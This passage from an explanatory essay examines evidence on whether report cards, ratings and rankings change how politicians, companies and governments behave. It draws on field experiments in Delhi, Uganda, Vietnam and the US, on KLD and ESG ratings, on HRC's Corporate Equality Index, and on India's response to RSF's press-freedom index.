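The experiment covered 240 wards. Two years before the 2012 city elections, two-thirds of the councilors learned that they had been chosen by lottery for a report card that a newspaper would publish just before the vote. Some also had a report card published halfway through the term. J-PAL, a research center that runs and promotes such trials, says the researchers had copies of the newspaper delivered door to door in some slums.

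In the published article, Banerjee, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2024) report that the chosen councilors shifted spending towards the poor in wards with many slums, compared both with councilors not chosen in the lottery and with chosen councilors in wards with fewer slums. The dividing line was the median ward, where slums covered 45% of the area. The 2019 draft presents this difference as a hypothesis, based on the mismatch between what residents wanted and what councilors funded, but the draft appeared seven years after the election, so the hypothesis may have been formed after the results were known.

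In a second experiment in the same city, auditors inspected garbage collection and public toilets in 100 wards, and the researchers mailed the findings privately to randomly chosen councilors. The councilors did not react, although they could have acted on the findings. The report cards therefore probably worked because other people would see them, not because they taught councilors something new.

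Banerjee and colleagues also studied how parties used the report cards. Delhi reserves some wards for women by lottery, which barred some sitting councilors from running again in their own ward. Among these councilors, those with a report card were substantially more likely to run in another ward, but only if the card showed strong spending on the poor. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that a record one standard deviation more favorable to the poor made such a councilor 23 percentage points more likely to win. Records weren't randomly assigned, so some of the 23 points may reflect the councilors' ability as politicians.

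These findings fit the sanctions view well, except that the sanction could be a reward. Councilors changed their behavior where poor voters were numerous, and parties later found seats for councilors with good records. If councilors had simply disliked bad press, they would have had the same reason to change in wards with few slums. Gaming was less of a risk because the report card scored the spending itself, using priorities that slum residents had stated. The researchers still had to assume that spending money on drains leads to better drains.

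### Publicity in a one-party state

Publicity can also expose a politician's record to people who dislike good conduct. Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012), in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, gave extra publicity to the activities of a random sample of delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly. On average, these delegates performed no better. Those with the greatest exposure participated less and were less likely to be re-elected.

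Malesky and colleagues present the experiment as a challenge to the assumption, common among foreign donors, that the press and nongovernmental organizations can do in authoritarian states what voters do in democracies. They argue that parliaments serve a different purpose in authoritarian states, and that publicity leads delegates there to keep quiet because those who ask ministers awkward questions in public have more to fear from the authorities than to gain from voters.

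The finding is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the lottery decided which delegates got publicity but not how heavily each was exposed to it, and delegates with high exposure may have differed in other ways. James Anderson disputed the conclusion in a World Bank working paper, *Sunshine works*. If Malesky and colleagues are right, their result supports the view that sanctions matter and suggests that the group issuing the grade may not control who imposes them. A newer field experiment in Vietnam, reported in Phan's *Safety in Numbers* (2025), deals with officials instead of politicians. Phan argues that where accountability is weak, transparency may backfire by changing what officials believe about the risks of corruption.

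### Warning letters to American legislators

The only one of these trials in a rich democracy tested a threat of bad publicity rather than a report card. Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, asked whether fact-checking could deter politicians from making false claims even if it did little to correct the public's beliefs. In the months before the November 2012 election, they wrote to a randomly chosen group of state legislators that a bad rating could damage their reputations and electoral prospects. All of the legislators came from states where the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had a local affiliate, according to a blog post by Nyhan.

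*The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (2015) reports that legislators who got the letters were "substantially less likely" to receive a negative rating or have their accuracy questioned in public. Fact-checkers seldom examine state legislators, so the comparison probably depends on a small number of cases. Legislators can also avoid bad ratings by making fewer checkable claims, so a drop in bad ratings doesn't necessarily mean they became more honest.

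This is the best experimental evidence for the reputation view among politicians, because nobody punished the legislators during the experiment. But the letters mentioned both reputation and the next election, so legislators could have responded to either. Sending some legislators a letter about embarrassment and others a letter about losing votes would separate the two motives. Being accurate is also easier for legislators than changing how they vote, so even a small expected loss could be enough to make them more careful.

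### Whether voters act on the information

If grades work by making politicians fear voters, it matters whether voters use them. Researchers tested this in Metaketa I, a coordinated set of field experiments that gave voters nonpartisan information about their politicians' performance before an election. Dunning and colleagues planned seven trials in six countries, each run by a separate team, and preregistered a joint analysis. Six trials in five countries went ahead.

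*Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) reported no evidence overall that such campaigns change how people vote. Some subgroups seemed to respond, but the researchers called those analyses exploratory. The overall result is much better evidence than a single trial would be, because the teams agreed beforehand on what to measure and could not leave out a disappointing result.

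This also fits the results of the Ugandan scorecard experiment. At the end of a survey in 2008, interviewers showed some voters their MP's grades. These voters raised their opinion of the MP if the grades were better than they had expected and lowered it if they were worse. Interviewers reached some of them again in 2011 and found that seeing the grades had made no difference to how they said they had voted.

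Grossman and colleagues reply that such campaigns usually come too late. A few weeks before polling day, parties have chosen their candidates, the ballot is set, and a lazy incumbent has no time to improve. They recommend publishing grades early and regularly, as ACODE did. The argument is reasonable and the 2016 results support it, but it depends on one trial in which the estimated effects on re-election were imprecise.

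Politicians might also respond to report cards because they expect voters to care, even if voters do not. Among Ugandan councilors, 74% of those whose scores went to voters worried that the scorecard would hurt their chances of re-election, compared with 65% of the others. This worry may fade if, over several elections, no one loses a seat because of a poor grade. Humphreys and Weinstein suggested that MPs "may have been right not to worry".

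### What separates effect from no effect

| Trial | What chance decided | Result | When the explanation came | View it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humphreys and Weinstein, Ugandan MPs | Whose voters got a workshop on the grades | No improvement, no effect on re-election | After the results | Sanctions |
| Grossman and Michelitch, Ugandan councilors | Whose voters got meetings on the scores | About zero on average, 0.17 standard deviations in competitive seats | Competition was part of the theory | Sanctions |
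| Banerjee and colleagues, Delhi councilors | Who would have a newspaper report card | More spending on the poor in wards with many slums | Presented as a hypothesis in a later draft | Sanctions, including rewards |
| Malesky and colleagues, Vietnamese delegates | Who got extra publicity | No average gain, less participation at high exposure | Theory of authoritarian parliaments, with a breakdown by exposure | Sanctions, from the state |
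| Nyhan and Reifler, US state legislators | Who got a warning letter | Fewer negative ratings | Deterrence was the starting hypothesis | Reputation or sanctions |
| Dunning and colleagues, voters in several countries | Who got information before an election | No overall effect on votes | Main test preregistered, conditions exploratory | Doubt that voters impose sanctions |

Advance notice seems to help but is not enough, since Ugandan MPs had more notice than Delhi councilors and did not improve. How much notice politicians need presumably depends on the task. A legislator can stop repeating a false claim immediately, but a councilor who wants to spend more on drains has to wait for the next budget.

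Competition for the seat is the best-supported explanation, but it does not explain why the two Ugandan trials differed. The median winning margin was 19 points for MPs and 22 for councilors, so MPs' seats were no safer. Only 58% of the MPs who ran again in 2011 won. Humphreys and Weinstein also did not find that the workshops affected election results more in the most competitive constituencies.

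The two Ugandan trials may differ less than they appear to. The average effect was close to zero in both, and the encouraging result comes from half of the councilors. The improvement of 0.17 standard deviations that Grossman and Michelitch found would be about five percentile points on the MPs' scale. That is within the range of uncertainty for the MPs' constituency work, so their trial was too small to rule out an effect of that size.

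Another possible difference is how much the politicians resisted. MPs could call on the police and allies in local government, and leaders of both the ruling party and the opposition attacked the MPs' scorecard. ACODE had consulted local officials about its criteria and trained councilors in their duties before scoring them, and 94% of the councilors thought the scheme should cover the whole country. Grossman and Michelitch suggest that this is why councilors did not sabotage it, and that politicians also fight less when less is at stake. They offered these explanations after the trial, and no experiment has randomly varied whether a rater consults politicians.

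Politicians made changes they could carry out themselves, such as filling in a school's application or moving money between budget lines. No trial showed better public services. But control over the outcome can't be the whole explanation, because MPs also control their own attendance.

It is less clear how many voters have to hear the grades. The workshops for MPs reached perhaps 10,000 people directly, and the meetings for councilors had about 27,000 attendances over two years, both a small part of the electorate. Councilors may have thought more voters knew their scores. Half of those whose scores were shared at the meetings said a large share of their constituents knew their score, compared with 37% of the others.

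Grossman and Michelitch expect their findings to apply where voters judge politicians mainly on competence, not where party or identity matters more. That excludes many of the legislators whom American advocacy groups grade. Delhi's report cards also gave poor residents information about something most of them already wanted, but a group that scores votes on a subject few constituents care about would first have to persuade them that it matters.

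## Do companies change their conduct or their paperwork?

A company's grade is easier to check against its conduct than a politician's, because many American factories must report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency. The best evidence comes from 2001 and 2003, when the ratings firm KLD widened its coverage.

### Poor ratings and toxic emissions

In *How firms respond to being rated* (2010), Chatterji and Toffel used this expansion to study whether ratings change what companies do. Their 2008 draft gives the detailed results for 653 small and mid-sized companies and compares the rated ones with those KLD never rated.

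Companies with a poor first rating cut their emissions by 0.64 log points more than the unrated companies. If both would otherwise have released 1,000 pounds, the poorly rated one would release about 530. The ratings may not have cut total pollution by almost half, though, because a log scale measures proportional change and gives small polluters a lot of weight. A drop from 100 pounds to none counts about twice as much as a drop from a million pounds to 100,000. Chatterji and Toffel put the effect at roughly one-sixth of a standard deviation, which is modest compared with the normal differences between companies.

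After a poor first rating, companies' penalty rate for breaking environmental rules also fell, to about 43% below what the trend among unrated companies would predict. Regulators impose these penalties, so companies could not have produced this result just by under-reporting their emissions.

The improvement came from companies that released more toxic chemicals per dollar of sales than was typical for their industry. Among these, a poor rating was associated with a cut of 0.74 log points and a penalty rate about 48% lower. Among cleaner companies, Chatterji and Toffel found no detectable difference between rated and unrated ones. They argue that the dirtier companies could still make cheap improvements, while the cleaner ones would have needed expensive new technology.

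Regression to the mean could explain some of the estimated reduction in emissions, because a company was more likely to get a poor first rating after an unusually bad year. The rated and unrated companies had similar trends in 1999 and 2000, but the bad year could have come later. However, Chatterji and colleagues found that companies with more KLD concerns had slightly more pollution and violations in later years, so the concerns probably recorded lasting problems as well as bad years. The rating probably reduced emissions, though perhaps by less than estimated.

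Chatterji and Toffel also repeated the comparison using only companies that KLD rated at some point in the period. The results held, so they are less likely to come from some peculiarity of the companies KLD left out.

### How rated rivals matter

Sharkey and Bromley used the same expansion to study whether a company pollutes less when KLD rates more of its rivals. Their sample was smaller, with 252 companies from 2000 to 2004. They identified rivals by how similar the companies' product descriptions were in their annual reports.

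On average, a company's emissions were about 6.6% lower the year after the share of its rivals with a rating rose by one percentage point. The direction of this effect is more credible than its size. At that rate, a ten-point rise would cut emissions by about half, which is hard to believe. Sharkey and Bromley also used a log scale, so a few small polluters that stopped reporting any releases could account for much of the estimated effect.

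Companies with good, mixed or neutral ratings cut emissions as more of their rivals were rated, whatever their industry. Poorly rated companies did so only in highly regulated industries, such as chemicals, paper and oil refining, or in very competitive ones. Sharkey told Chicago Booth Review that third-party ratings seem to work best alongside regulation and market forces. This limits how well ratings can make up for missing regulation, because the worst performers seem to ignore their rated rivals where the law is weakest.

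The two studies differ on which companies respond. Chatterji and Toffel found that poorly rated companies improved more than better-rated ones. Sharkey and Bromley found that companies with good, mixed or neutral ratings also cut emissions relative to unrated companies, by an estimated amount at least as large as for poorly rated companies. If a neutral rating has the same effect as a bad one, shame cannot be the main reason companies respond. Managers may pay more attention to pollution once they know an outsider is watching it. The samples and controls differ, so neither study refutes the other.

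Sharkey and Bromley considered whether companies were only trying to raise their ratings, in which case ratings should have improved while emissions stayed the same. Instead, the rated companies' reported emissions fell, and the share of them with good ratings also fell, from 11.5% in 2001 to 4.7% in 2004. This is a weak test because KLD added many smaller companies in 2003, which may have had fewer environmental programs to earn "strengths". Companies also report their own emissions, although they face fines for misreporting.

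### A good rating that reduced giving

KLD also rated charitable giving, but these ratings seem to have had the opposite of their intended effect. In the early 1990s it began listing large American companies as generous if they gave at least 1.5% of their pretax profits to charity. KLD was a business, but its founders had aims like those of an advocacy group. One, Peter Kinder, called social investing "another voice for social change", and another, Steven Lydenberg, hoped companies without the generous rating would start giving more.

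Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos of Brigham Young University reported in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that companies the ratings firm KLD rated as generous cut their charitable giving by about 25%, from an average of just above 2% of pretax profits to about 1.5%. Companies below the threshold for that rating did not respond.

Lewis and Carlos think managers did not want to look generous. Most business leaders at the time believed that a company's job was to make money for its shareholders, and a public award for giving some of it away invited questions. Financial analysts and institutional investors did penalize companies with favorable ratings, though more slowly than the companies cut their giving. Lewis and Carlos therefore suspect that managers expected the penalty.

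Regression to the mean is a less likely explanation here than for the pollution results. The generous companies had given more than the others for many years before KLD rated anyone, so their high giving was not just one good year. Another possible explanation is that some managers learned from the rating that they were giving more than they needed to, since average giving fell to almost exactly the level KLD required. Those managers would have kept the generous label, while managers who feared the label would have dropped below 1.5%. Counting how many companies settled just above that line and how many just below would help tell the two motives apart.

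Few investors object when a company has fewer chemical leaks, but many objected to corporate charity in the 1990s. A good grade for giving could hurt a company with its investors, somewhat as a high score from a liberal group can hurt a congressman in a conservative district.

### What investors do with a rating

KLD's successors sell ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records. Governance covers how a company runs itself, such as who sits on its board. If ESG ratings change conduct through investors, funds should buy and sell shares based on them, and companies should respond to those trades.

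Funds do react to ratings, but slowly. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, in *The economic impact of ESG ratings*, compared five major ratings and found that only the one from MSCI, which now owns KLD's ratings, could explain what American funds with an ESG mandate held. An earlier version covered more than 4,500 changes in MSCI ratings between 2013 and 2020, according to a summary by FaithInvest, a nonprofit for religious investors. On average, ESG funds' ownership of a company was 13.1% lower two years after a downgrade and 17.1% higher two years after an upgrade.

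These percentages are smaller than they sound. If ESG funds hold 2% of a company's shares, a 13.1% drop leaves them with about 1.74%. The stock price also responded slowly to rating changes, so a chief executive might not notice the sanction for some time, or might blame the lower price on something else.

Companies responded much less than funds did. In the earlier version, Berg, Heeb and Kölbel found no significant effect of upgrades or downgrades on companies' capital spending. After a rating change, companies adjusted their ESG practices only on governance. A company can change its board or its rules on executive pay without changing anything in its factories, so this result would fit managers wanting a better grade at the lowest cost. It could also mean that governance is the only part of the rating that managers can change quickly.

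Berg, Heeb and Kölbel infer from the gradual response that fund managers use ratings mainly to satisfy their funds' own rules, not to learn something new about a company. *Do Mutual Funds Respond to Mechanical Changes in ESG Ratings* supports this. It examines company ratings that changed mechanically, with no change in what the company did. ESG funds became more likely to pick companies whose ratings had risen this way, though funds that already held the shares did not buy more. A higher rating can therefore attract new ESG funds even when a company's conduct has not improved.

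### Why raters disagree

A company may get a good grade from one rater and a bad one from another for the same conduct. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six prominent ESG raters and found correlations between pairs of raters ranging from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Credit ratings, which assess whether a borrower will repay its debts, had a correlation of 0.92. An earlier version of the paper, with five raters, found an average of 0.61, according to MIT's Sloan business school.

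Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon traced the disagreement between raters to three sources. Scope is the choice of subjects, such as whether to count lobbying at all. Measurement is the choice of evidence on a subject, such as whether to judge pollution by a company's policy or by its emissions. Weight is how much each subject counts. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. The mix varied a lot between pairs of raters. Scope explained 81% of the disagreement between KLD's and MSCI's ratings, although MSCI owned both. It explained only 18% of the disagreement between KLD and another rater, Sustainalytics.

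In an invented example, two raters grade the same three companies. Both use the same staff survey and give every item equal weight.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: pollution, judged by published policy | 90 | 60 | 40 |
| Rater 1: treatment of staff | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| **Rater 1: overall** | **80** | **60** | **45** |
| Rater 2: pollution, judged by emissions | 30 | 60 | 80 |
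| Rater 2: treatment of staff | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Rater 2: lobbying | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| **Rater 2: overall** | **40** | **60** | **70** |

One rater ranks Alder first and the other ranks it last, and their scores are 40 points apart. Replacing the policy score with the emissions score would lower Alder's average from 80 to 50, so measurement accounts for 30 of those points. Adding lobbying lowers the average by the other 10, to 40.

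Suppose Alder could install a $1 million filter that raises its emissions score from 30 to 60, and so its overall score with Rater 2 from 40 to 50. If every investor followed Rater 2, and the better score were worth $1.5 million to Alder, it would buy the filter. If half of the investors followed Rater 1, whose score would not change, the filter would be worth only $750,000 and Alder would not buy it. Alder can also advertise its first place with Rater 1 and ignore Rater 2.

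Disagreement over measurement probably weakens companies' incentives the most. If two raters disagree only about weights, a company that cuts its emissions still improves its score with both, but if they measure pollution differently, they may not agree that it has improved.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found a "rater effect", in which a rater's overall opinion of a company affects its marks on particular subjects. A company with a good reputation may then get a better mark on pollution than it has earned, while one with a bad reputation may get too little credit for installing a new filter.

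Disagreement among ESG raters has some benefits. Investors who care about different things can choose different raters, and Alder's impressive written policy does not mislead Rater 2. But a company needs to know which conduct will raise its grade, and the raters often contradict each other on this.

### The Corporate Equality Index

An advocacy group can avoid this problem if its scorecard is the main one in its field and its criteria are public. The Human Rights Campaign (HRC), the largest LGBTQ+ civil rights organization in the United States, has published its Corporate Equality Index since 2002. HRC surveys large American employers every year, and its staff check the answers against documents the companies submit.

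The criteria for 2026 are in the Human Rights Campaign Foundation's *State of the Workplace for LGBTQ+ Americans and Corporate Equality Index 2026* (2026). The points fall into three rough groups:

| What earns the points | Points | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Equal benefits for spouses and partners, including help with starting a family | 20 | Benefits that employees can use |
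| Health insurance that covers transgender employees' medical needs | 25 | Benefits that employees can use |
| Staff training, data collection, an employee group, outreach | 35 | Activities |
| Rules against discrimination, a benefits guide, gender transition guidelines, rules for suppliers and donations | 20 | Mostly written documents |

HRC can also deduct up to 25 points, for example if a company lobbies against LGBTQ+ equality or demonstrably breaks its own written policy. How a company actually treats its employees therefore affects its score mainly when something has gone wrong and HRC has heard about it. HRC also scores training because, as it tells companies, "policy does not equal practice".

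Still, almost half of the index's points are for benefits that cost the company money and that employees can claim, rather than for paperwork. This makes the history of the insurance criterion the best evidence that the index has changed conduct.

From 2006 to 2011 a company could meet the insurance standard by covering one of five kinds of care or leave for transgender employees. Most rated companies covered only mental health care, short-term leave for surgery, or both. In 2009 the Human Rights Campaign announced that from the 2012 edition a top score would require full coverage of medically necessary care. It then advised employers and insurance companies on how to provide it. Gay City News' *Human Rights Campaign releases 2025 Corporate Equality Index* counts 46 companies with at least one inclusive plan in 2009, 421 in 2015 and 1,317 in 2025.

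HRC rates more companies than it used to, but that cannot explain why the share of rated companies offering such plans rose from 8% in 2009 to 91% in 2026. Insurers may have started to offer the plans even without the index, and the companies that wanted them may have been the most eager to join it. HRC also rates the whole Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, whether or not they reply, so there is no obvious comparison group. The case for an effect is that companies stopped at the cheapest option while it earned full marks and moved beyond it after HRC raised the standard.

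### Rising and falling top scores

The number of top scores is a poorer guide to conduct, because HRC has changed what a company needs for 100 points:

| Edition | Companies rated | Top scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 319 | 13 |
| 2022 | 1,271 | about 840 |
| 2023–24 | 1,384 | 545 |
| 2025 | 1,449 | 765 |
| 2026 | 1,450 | 534 |

In 2022, 66% of participants had a perfect score, according to Medill on the Hill's *HRC corporate support for LGBTQ workplace equality continues to rise* (2022). SHRM, an association of human resources managers, reported record participation in the next edition. HRC had made the test harder for that edition, so the fall in perfect scores does not mean that about 300 companies had become worse employers. According to Queerency, a company now needed written guidelines for supporting employees through a gender transition and at least five kinds of outreach to LGBTQ+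 people.

The number of companies with transition guidelines rose from 660 in the 2022 edition to 974 in 2023–24 and 1,172 in 2025, growing far faster than the number of rated companies. This is good evidence that the index leads companies to produce the documents it scores. However, some may have already had guidelines and submitted them only once they earned points, and nobody has shown how often managers followed them. The criterion is also easy to meet, because a company can adapt HRC's own template.

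HRC argues that a high score is good business. It reports that over 15 years the top quarter of companies on the index had an average net income of 14.29%, compared with 1.75% for the lowest scorers. But profitable companies can more easily afford generous benefits, so the profits may have come first. HRC points out that the lower scorers did better from 2004 to 2007 and fell behind only after the 2008 financial crisis, but many things changed in 2008 besides companies' benefits.

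### When companies left the index

A few companies began to withdraw publicly from the Human Rights Campaign Foundation's survey in 2024, under pressure from conservative activists. The foundation's *Corporate Equality Index 2025* (2025) still reported a record 1,449 rated companies, but a year later the number of Fortune 500 companies submitting the survey had fallen from 377 to 131. The farm-supplies retailer Tractor Supply is among those that have left, according to Hotspots Magazine's *More Than Half of Fortune 500 Abandon HRC LGBTQ Survey* (2026).

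HRC's spokesman wrote in Todd's *New HRC Foundation Research Underscores Strength and Strain of Moment* that many of the companies that left have federal contracts. Donald Trump's administration had issued executive orders against diversity programs and threatened investigations, so a public score of 100 could now cost a contractor money. As with KLD's generous companies, some managers probably decided that a good grade had become a liability.

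HRC and its opponents agree that leaving the index does not show that a company has changed its policies. In *The Corporate Equality Scorecard Nobody Asked for Is Finally in Retreat*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Mendenhall (2026) welcomed the withdrawals but warned that a company could stop filing and carry on as before. This would be the reverse of symbolic compliance, because the company would keep the practice but stop reporting it.

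HRC also reports that companies sustained or increased their use of every scored policy between the two editions, but that analysis covers only companies that submitted the survey. If 100 companies offered a benefit and half of them dropped it and left the index, the remaining 50 would all still offer it, and the analysis would show no decline.

HRC's totals for all rated companies are not much better, because they include companies that have stopped submitting the survey. HRC rates these companies on their last survey, marks the score "unverified" and lowers it if public information shows that they have dropped a scored policy. In the 2026 edition, 376 Fortune 500 companies had ratings based on a survey, so about 245 of those surveys were old. Southern Company, an electric utility, kept an unverified 100, while Regions Financial, a bank that had scored 100 in 2022, now had an unverified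 60. A company that quietly dropped a benefit could keep its points. Even so, the number of rated companies with transition guidelines fell from 1,172 to 1,135.

HRC also made a top score easier to get in 2026. A company now needs only one kind of training and one kind of outreach, while Mendenhall says it previously needed four kinds of training and five of outreach. He accuses HRC of lowering the standard to protect its headline numbers, but that is a guess about its motives. Easier criteria should have produced more top scores, so the 30% fall probably understates how many companies have pulled back from the index. The change also makes any rise in training and outreach between the two editions hard to interpret.

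HRC's survey of American workers suggests that some practices changed. In the 2026 report, 39.1% of workers said their employer had reduced, renamed or ended at least one diversity practice in the past year. Of these workers, 54.2% had experienced stigma or bias at work, compared with 24.9% of those whose employers had kept their practices. The survey is not limited to companies on the index, and renaming a program may change nothing for staff. Workers who have experienced stigma or bias may also be more likely to notice what their employer has cut.

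Researchers could study how the scored policies affect employees by linking companies' scores to insurance claims or federal discrimination complaints. They could compare companies that adopted transition guidelines after HRC began requiring them with similar companies that already had them. Complaint counts could mislead, because a company that explains its policy well may receive more complaints at first, as employees learn what they can complain about.

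## Do governments respond to press-freedom indices and other country rankings?

Governments cannot opt out of the World Press Freedom Index the way companies can stop filling in a rater's survey, because Reporters Without Borders (RSF) ranks countries whether or not they cooperate. India has tried to improve its rank in both this index and the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking. It rose from 133rd to 63rd in the Bank's ranking between the 2010 and 2020 editions, but fell from 133rd to 157th in RSF's between 2016 and 2026.

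### How RSF scores a country

RSF selects the experts in each country who answer the questionnaire on which its five equally weighted scores are based. The 2023 edition had 117 questions and sub-questions, according to Newslaundry's *Press freedom index* (2023), an explainer from an Indian news site. The scores also draw on RSF's tally of abuses, in which a murder counts for more than an arrest.

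The questions within each of the five scores have equal weight, according to The Communication Initiative. If the 117 questions were divided evenly, each score would be based on about 23, and one question would be worth a little under one point out of 100 in the final score. So a government that repealed a single bad law would probably gain only a point or two.

Governments do not control everything that Reporters Without Borders (RSF) scores. The economic questions cover pressure from advertisers and media owners, and the social ones cover hostility to reporters because of their sex, ethnicity or religion. *The World Press Freedom Index*, an older RSF page, states that the index does not rank public policies, though governments have a major effect on their country's place.

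### Why ranks from different years are hard to compare

RSF has changed the index's questionnaire, scale and list of countries. According to RSF's *Detailed methodology* (2007), that year's index covered 169 countries and used 50 questions. DW Akademie, the training arm of a German broadcaster, described an earlier scale that ran the other way, with 0 as the best score and 100 as the worst. RSF therefore used quite different methods to rank India 80th in 2002 and 157th in 2026.

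The biggest change in method came in 2022, when RSF adopted a new definition of press freedom, the five scores it uses now and a questionnaire with 123 questions. RSF (2022) warned readers to be careful when comparing that year's ranks and scores with those from 2021. The trade magazine Press Gazette repeated the warning in *World Press Freedom Index 2022* (2022) but compared the two years to give context.

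Hong Kong fell from 80th in RSF's 2021 index to 148th in 2022, after police action had forced two large independent news outlets, Apple Daily and Stand News, to close, according to Global Voices' *Hong Kong’s press freedom plunged from satisfactory to a ‘difficult situation’* (2022). Press freedom had plainly got worse, but RSF also changed its method in the 2022 edition, so the 68-place fall does not measure how much worse. RSF would have to score both years with the same method to separate the decline in press freedom from the effect of the new method.

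Even when an index's method stays the same, a country's rank can change because of events unrelated to the index. InPublishing (2026) reported that Syria rose 36 places in 2026, from 177th to 141st, a year after the fall of Bashar al-Assad. The new authorities may care about their ranking, but the rise followed a change of power rather than a campaign to improve the score.

### India's Index Monitoring Cell

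Early in 2020, India's cabinet secretary, its most senior civil servant, directed 18 ministries to find ways to improve the country's position in 32 international indices. The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting, which was responsible for the press-freedom index, set up an Index Monitoring Cell in a memorandum dated March 27, which the Indian news site The Wire (2020) described in detail.

A new Indian government cell was instructed in a memorandum to study RSF's press-freedom index and the "parameters related to it, in order to arrive at actionable items". Most of its members were officials, and the Press Council of India nominated two journalists. The cell could rank India's states on press freedom to make them compete with each other. The ministry also planned a website to show foreigners what the government had done. An official told ThePrint that ranking higher in such indices would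 improve India's image and attract opportunities (*New panel of officials, ‘credible journalists’ to help improve India’s press freedom* (2020)).

Some of these plans could have helped journalists, but others could have raised India's rank without helping anyone. The government's public statements also conflicted with the cell's task. RSF's 2020 ranking, published on April 22, put India 142nd, down two places. On May 3 the information minister, Prakash Javadekar, tweeted that the Indian media enjoyed "absolute freedom" and promised to "expose" surveys that suggested otherwise. The cell held its first meeting eleven days later.

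The Hindu (2021), a national newspaper, obtained the cell's report, which describes contacts with RSF. An official wrote to RSF's chairman in April 2020 to ask for the criteria. In September, India's ambassador to France, Javed Ashraf, met RSF's secretary general and the head of its Asia-Pacific desk. He argued that the government's openness to criticism, such as criticism of its purchase of Rafale fighter jets, was a sign of press freedom.

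The RSF representatives asked about Jammu and Kashmir, where an internet shutdown had begun in August 2019 and lasted nearly a year. Ashraf replied that the shutdown was for security and that reporters could get online at government kiosks. He also said that many reported attacks on journalists came from general disorder and that Western media misrepresented them as targeting by the state. If he was right about particular incidents, RSF should have corrected its tally. But according to the minutes reported by The Hindu, he defended India's record and did not offer to change it.

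RSF put India 142nd again in 2021. This is weak evidence that the cell failed, because each ranking mainly covers the previous year and the cell had worked for less than eight months of 2020. The later ranks are more telling:

| Edition | India's rank | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 140 | |
| 2020 | 142 | Government had just set up the cell |
| 2021 | 142 | First ranking to cover the cell's work |
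| 2022 | 150 | New RSF method |
| 2023 | 161 | |
| 2024 | 159 | |
| 2025 | 151 | |
| 2026 | 157 | |

The new method may explain the fall in 2022, but not the further 11 places India lost in 2023. India rose to 151st in 2025, still nine places below its rank when the cell started.

The government put more effort into disputing the index. In 2024 it approached a large Indian think tank about a homegrown index of democracy. A year later a junior minister, L. Murugan, told Parliament that India "does not need validation from foreign organisations", according to Newslaundry's *‘India doesn’t need validation from foreign organisations’*.

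### How fair are India's objections?

The Ministry of Information and Broadcasting rejected RSF's press-freedom ranking in a written answer to Parliament, *Justice for Journalists* (2024). Its main objections were that RSF used a very small sample, gave little or no weight to the fundamentals of democracy, and followed a questionable method that was not transparent.

The dispute over the sample began with a 2020 note by NITI Aayog, the Indian government's think tank. The note counted 18 organizations and about 150 correspondents and other experts, or roughly one respondent per country. In 2023 Daniel Bastard of RSF told Newslaundry that the figure was "totally made up". He said that about 1,800 people had answered, or ten per country, and that RSF had surveyed only individuals, not organizations, since at least 2013.

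NITI Aayog probably took its figures from an old description of RSF's method, one RSF had since dropped. RSF's account of its 2007 method lists 15 partner organizations and 130 correspondents, along with journalists, researchers, jurists and activists, and NITI Aayog's numbers look like a slightly later version of that list. RSF has not been entirely clear either, since its 2022 announcement mentioned "hundreds" of experts, an odd way to describe 1,800.

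Ten respondents is still a small number. If experts' scores for the same country had a standard deviation of 15 points out of 100, the average of ten answers would have a standard error of 15/√10, or about 4.7 points. That could move a country many places in the ranking where scores are close. Asking the same ten people every year would make the trend more reliable but would not remove any bias in how RSF chose them.

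The complaint about democracy is partly a misunderstanding, because RSF says it judges conditions for journalists, not political systems. But some of its comparisons are hard to believe. In 2023 it ranked India 161st, behind Uzbekistan (137th) and Taliban-ruled Afghanistan (152nd). India ranked four places below Belarus on safety, although Belarus had 46 journalists in detention and RSF listed 12 detained and one killed in India. Newslaundry suggested that online threats and harassment might explain India's lower safety ranking.

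Two other factors could explain why India ranks below Uzbekistan. A country with hardly any independent reporters has few people to arrest or attack, so a count of abuses can make it look safer. Experts may also judge by what they are used to, so an Indian editor who remembers a freer press might give lower marks than an Uzbek editor would for the same conditions. Both problems weaken the claim that press freedom is worse in India than in Uzbekistan, but neither casts much doubt on whether journalists in India face serious pressure.

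*Beyond the Ranking*, an article by a law lecturer (Gupta, 2026), gives evidence of pressure on the Indian press that does not come from a questionnaire. The authorities use criminal defamation, sedition provisions and an anti-terrorism law against journalists, and many news organizations rely on government advertising. A better survey sample might change India's rank, but it would not change these laws or the advertising budget.

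### Has the index ever changed a law?

No government appears to have cited its rank in RSF's press-freedom index as the reason for changing a press law, and no published study seems to have estimated the index's effect on how governments treat journalists. RSF's older page on the index says that many heads of state and government "fear its annual publication", but gives no evidence.

India cared enough about its press-freedom rank to assign officials to it and send an ambassador to argue about it. This gives some support to the reputation view, but a government can care about its rank without reforming. A government that did reform might also prefer not to credit a foreign campaign group, so its public statements would not reveal the group's influence. Kelley's study of the American trafficking report got around this problem by using leaked diplomatic cables, but nobody seems to have done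 the same for press freedom.

The index's effect on governments is also hard to study. RSF ranks nearly every country, so there are few unranked ones for comparison, and those it left out in its early years were ones it lacked data on. Press freedom is hard to measure independently, because other indices also rely on expert opinion and their experts may have seen RSF's rankings.

Researchers could compare countries just above and just below the lines between RSF's five categories, which run from "good" to "very serious", much as Humphreys and Weinstein did with Ugandan MPs' letter grades. If governments just below a line later repealed more restrictive laws, or released more jailed journalists, than those just above it, the label would be a likely cause. Researchers could take the laws from statute books and the jailings from the count of an organization other than RSF. But few countries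 would lie close to any one line, so the study would need many years of data under one method, and RSF's present method dates only from 2022.

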